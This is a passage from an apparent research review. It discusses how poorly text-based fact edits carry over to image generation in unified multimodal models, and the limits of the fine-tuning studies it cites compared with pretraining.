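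Facts changed through text also transfer poorly to images. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, edited the weights of three unified models so that they would complete sentences with altered facts, such as that apples are blue. They then asked for pictures without mentioning the new fact. In the best case, 76 percent of the edits succeeded in text, but only 18.5 percent of the pictures showed the change. The text test was lenient because it checked only the first token of the answer, and some facts, such as who created a work, are hard to show in a picture. When a model wrote out the relevant fact before drawing, the share of pictures showing the change rose in every case, from 10 to 28 percent in one model.

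### From fine-tuning to pretraining

All of these researchers started from finished models and changed them with direct edits or a small amount of training on invented or narrow material. Most of the models they changed are small and have published weights. Those in the persona and unlearning studies have 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the one Singh and colleagues trained has 7 billion. None of the models they changed is a leading commercial system.

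It's unclear whether facts learned from images would be easier or harder for a large model to use in text if it learned them during pretraining, the long initial stage of training on huge collections of data. Pretraining mixes pictures, captions and text on the same subjects, and the persona and drawing experiments both suggest that such mixtures help. But the experiments taught the invented facts under unusually favorable conditions, with 25 to 100 pictures of each item and repeated passes over them, whereas a rare fact may appear in a single photograph among billions. None of these studies trained a model from the start on pictures of a subject that its text left out.
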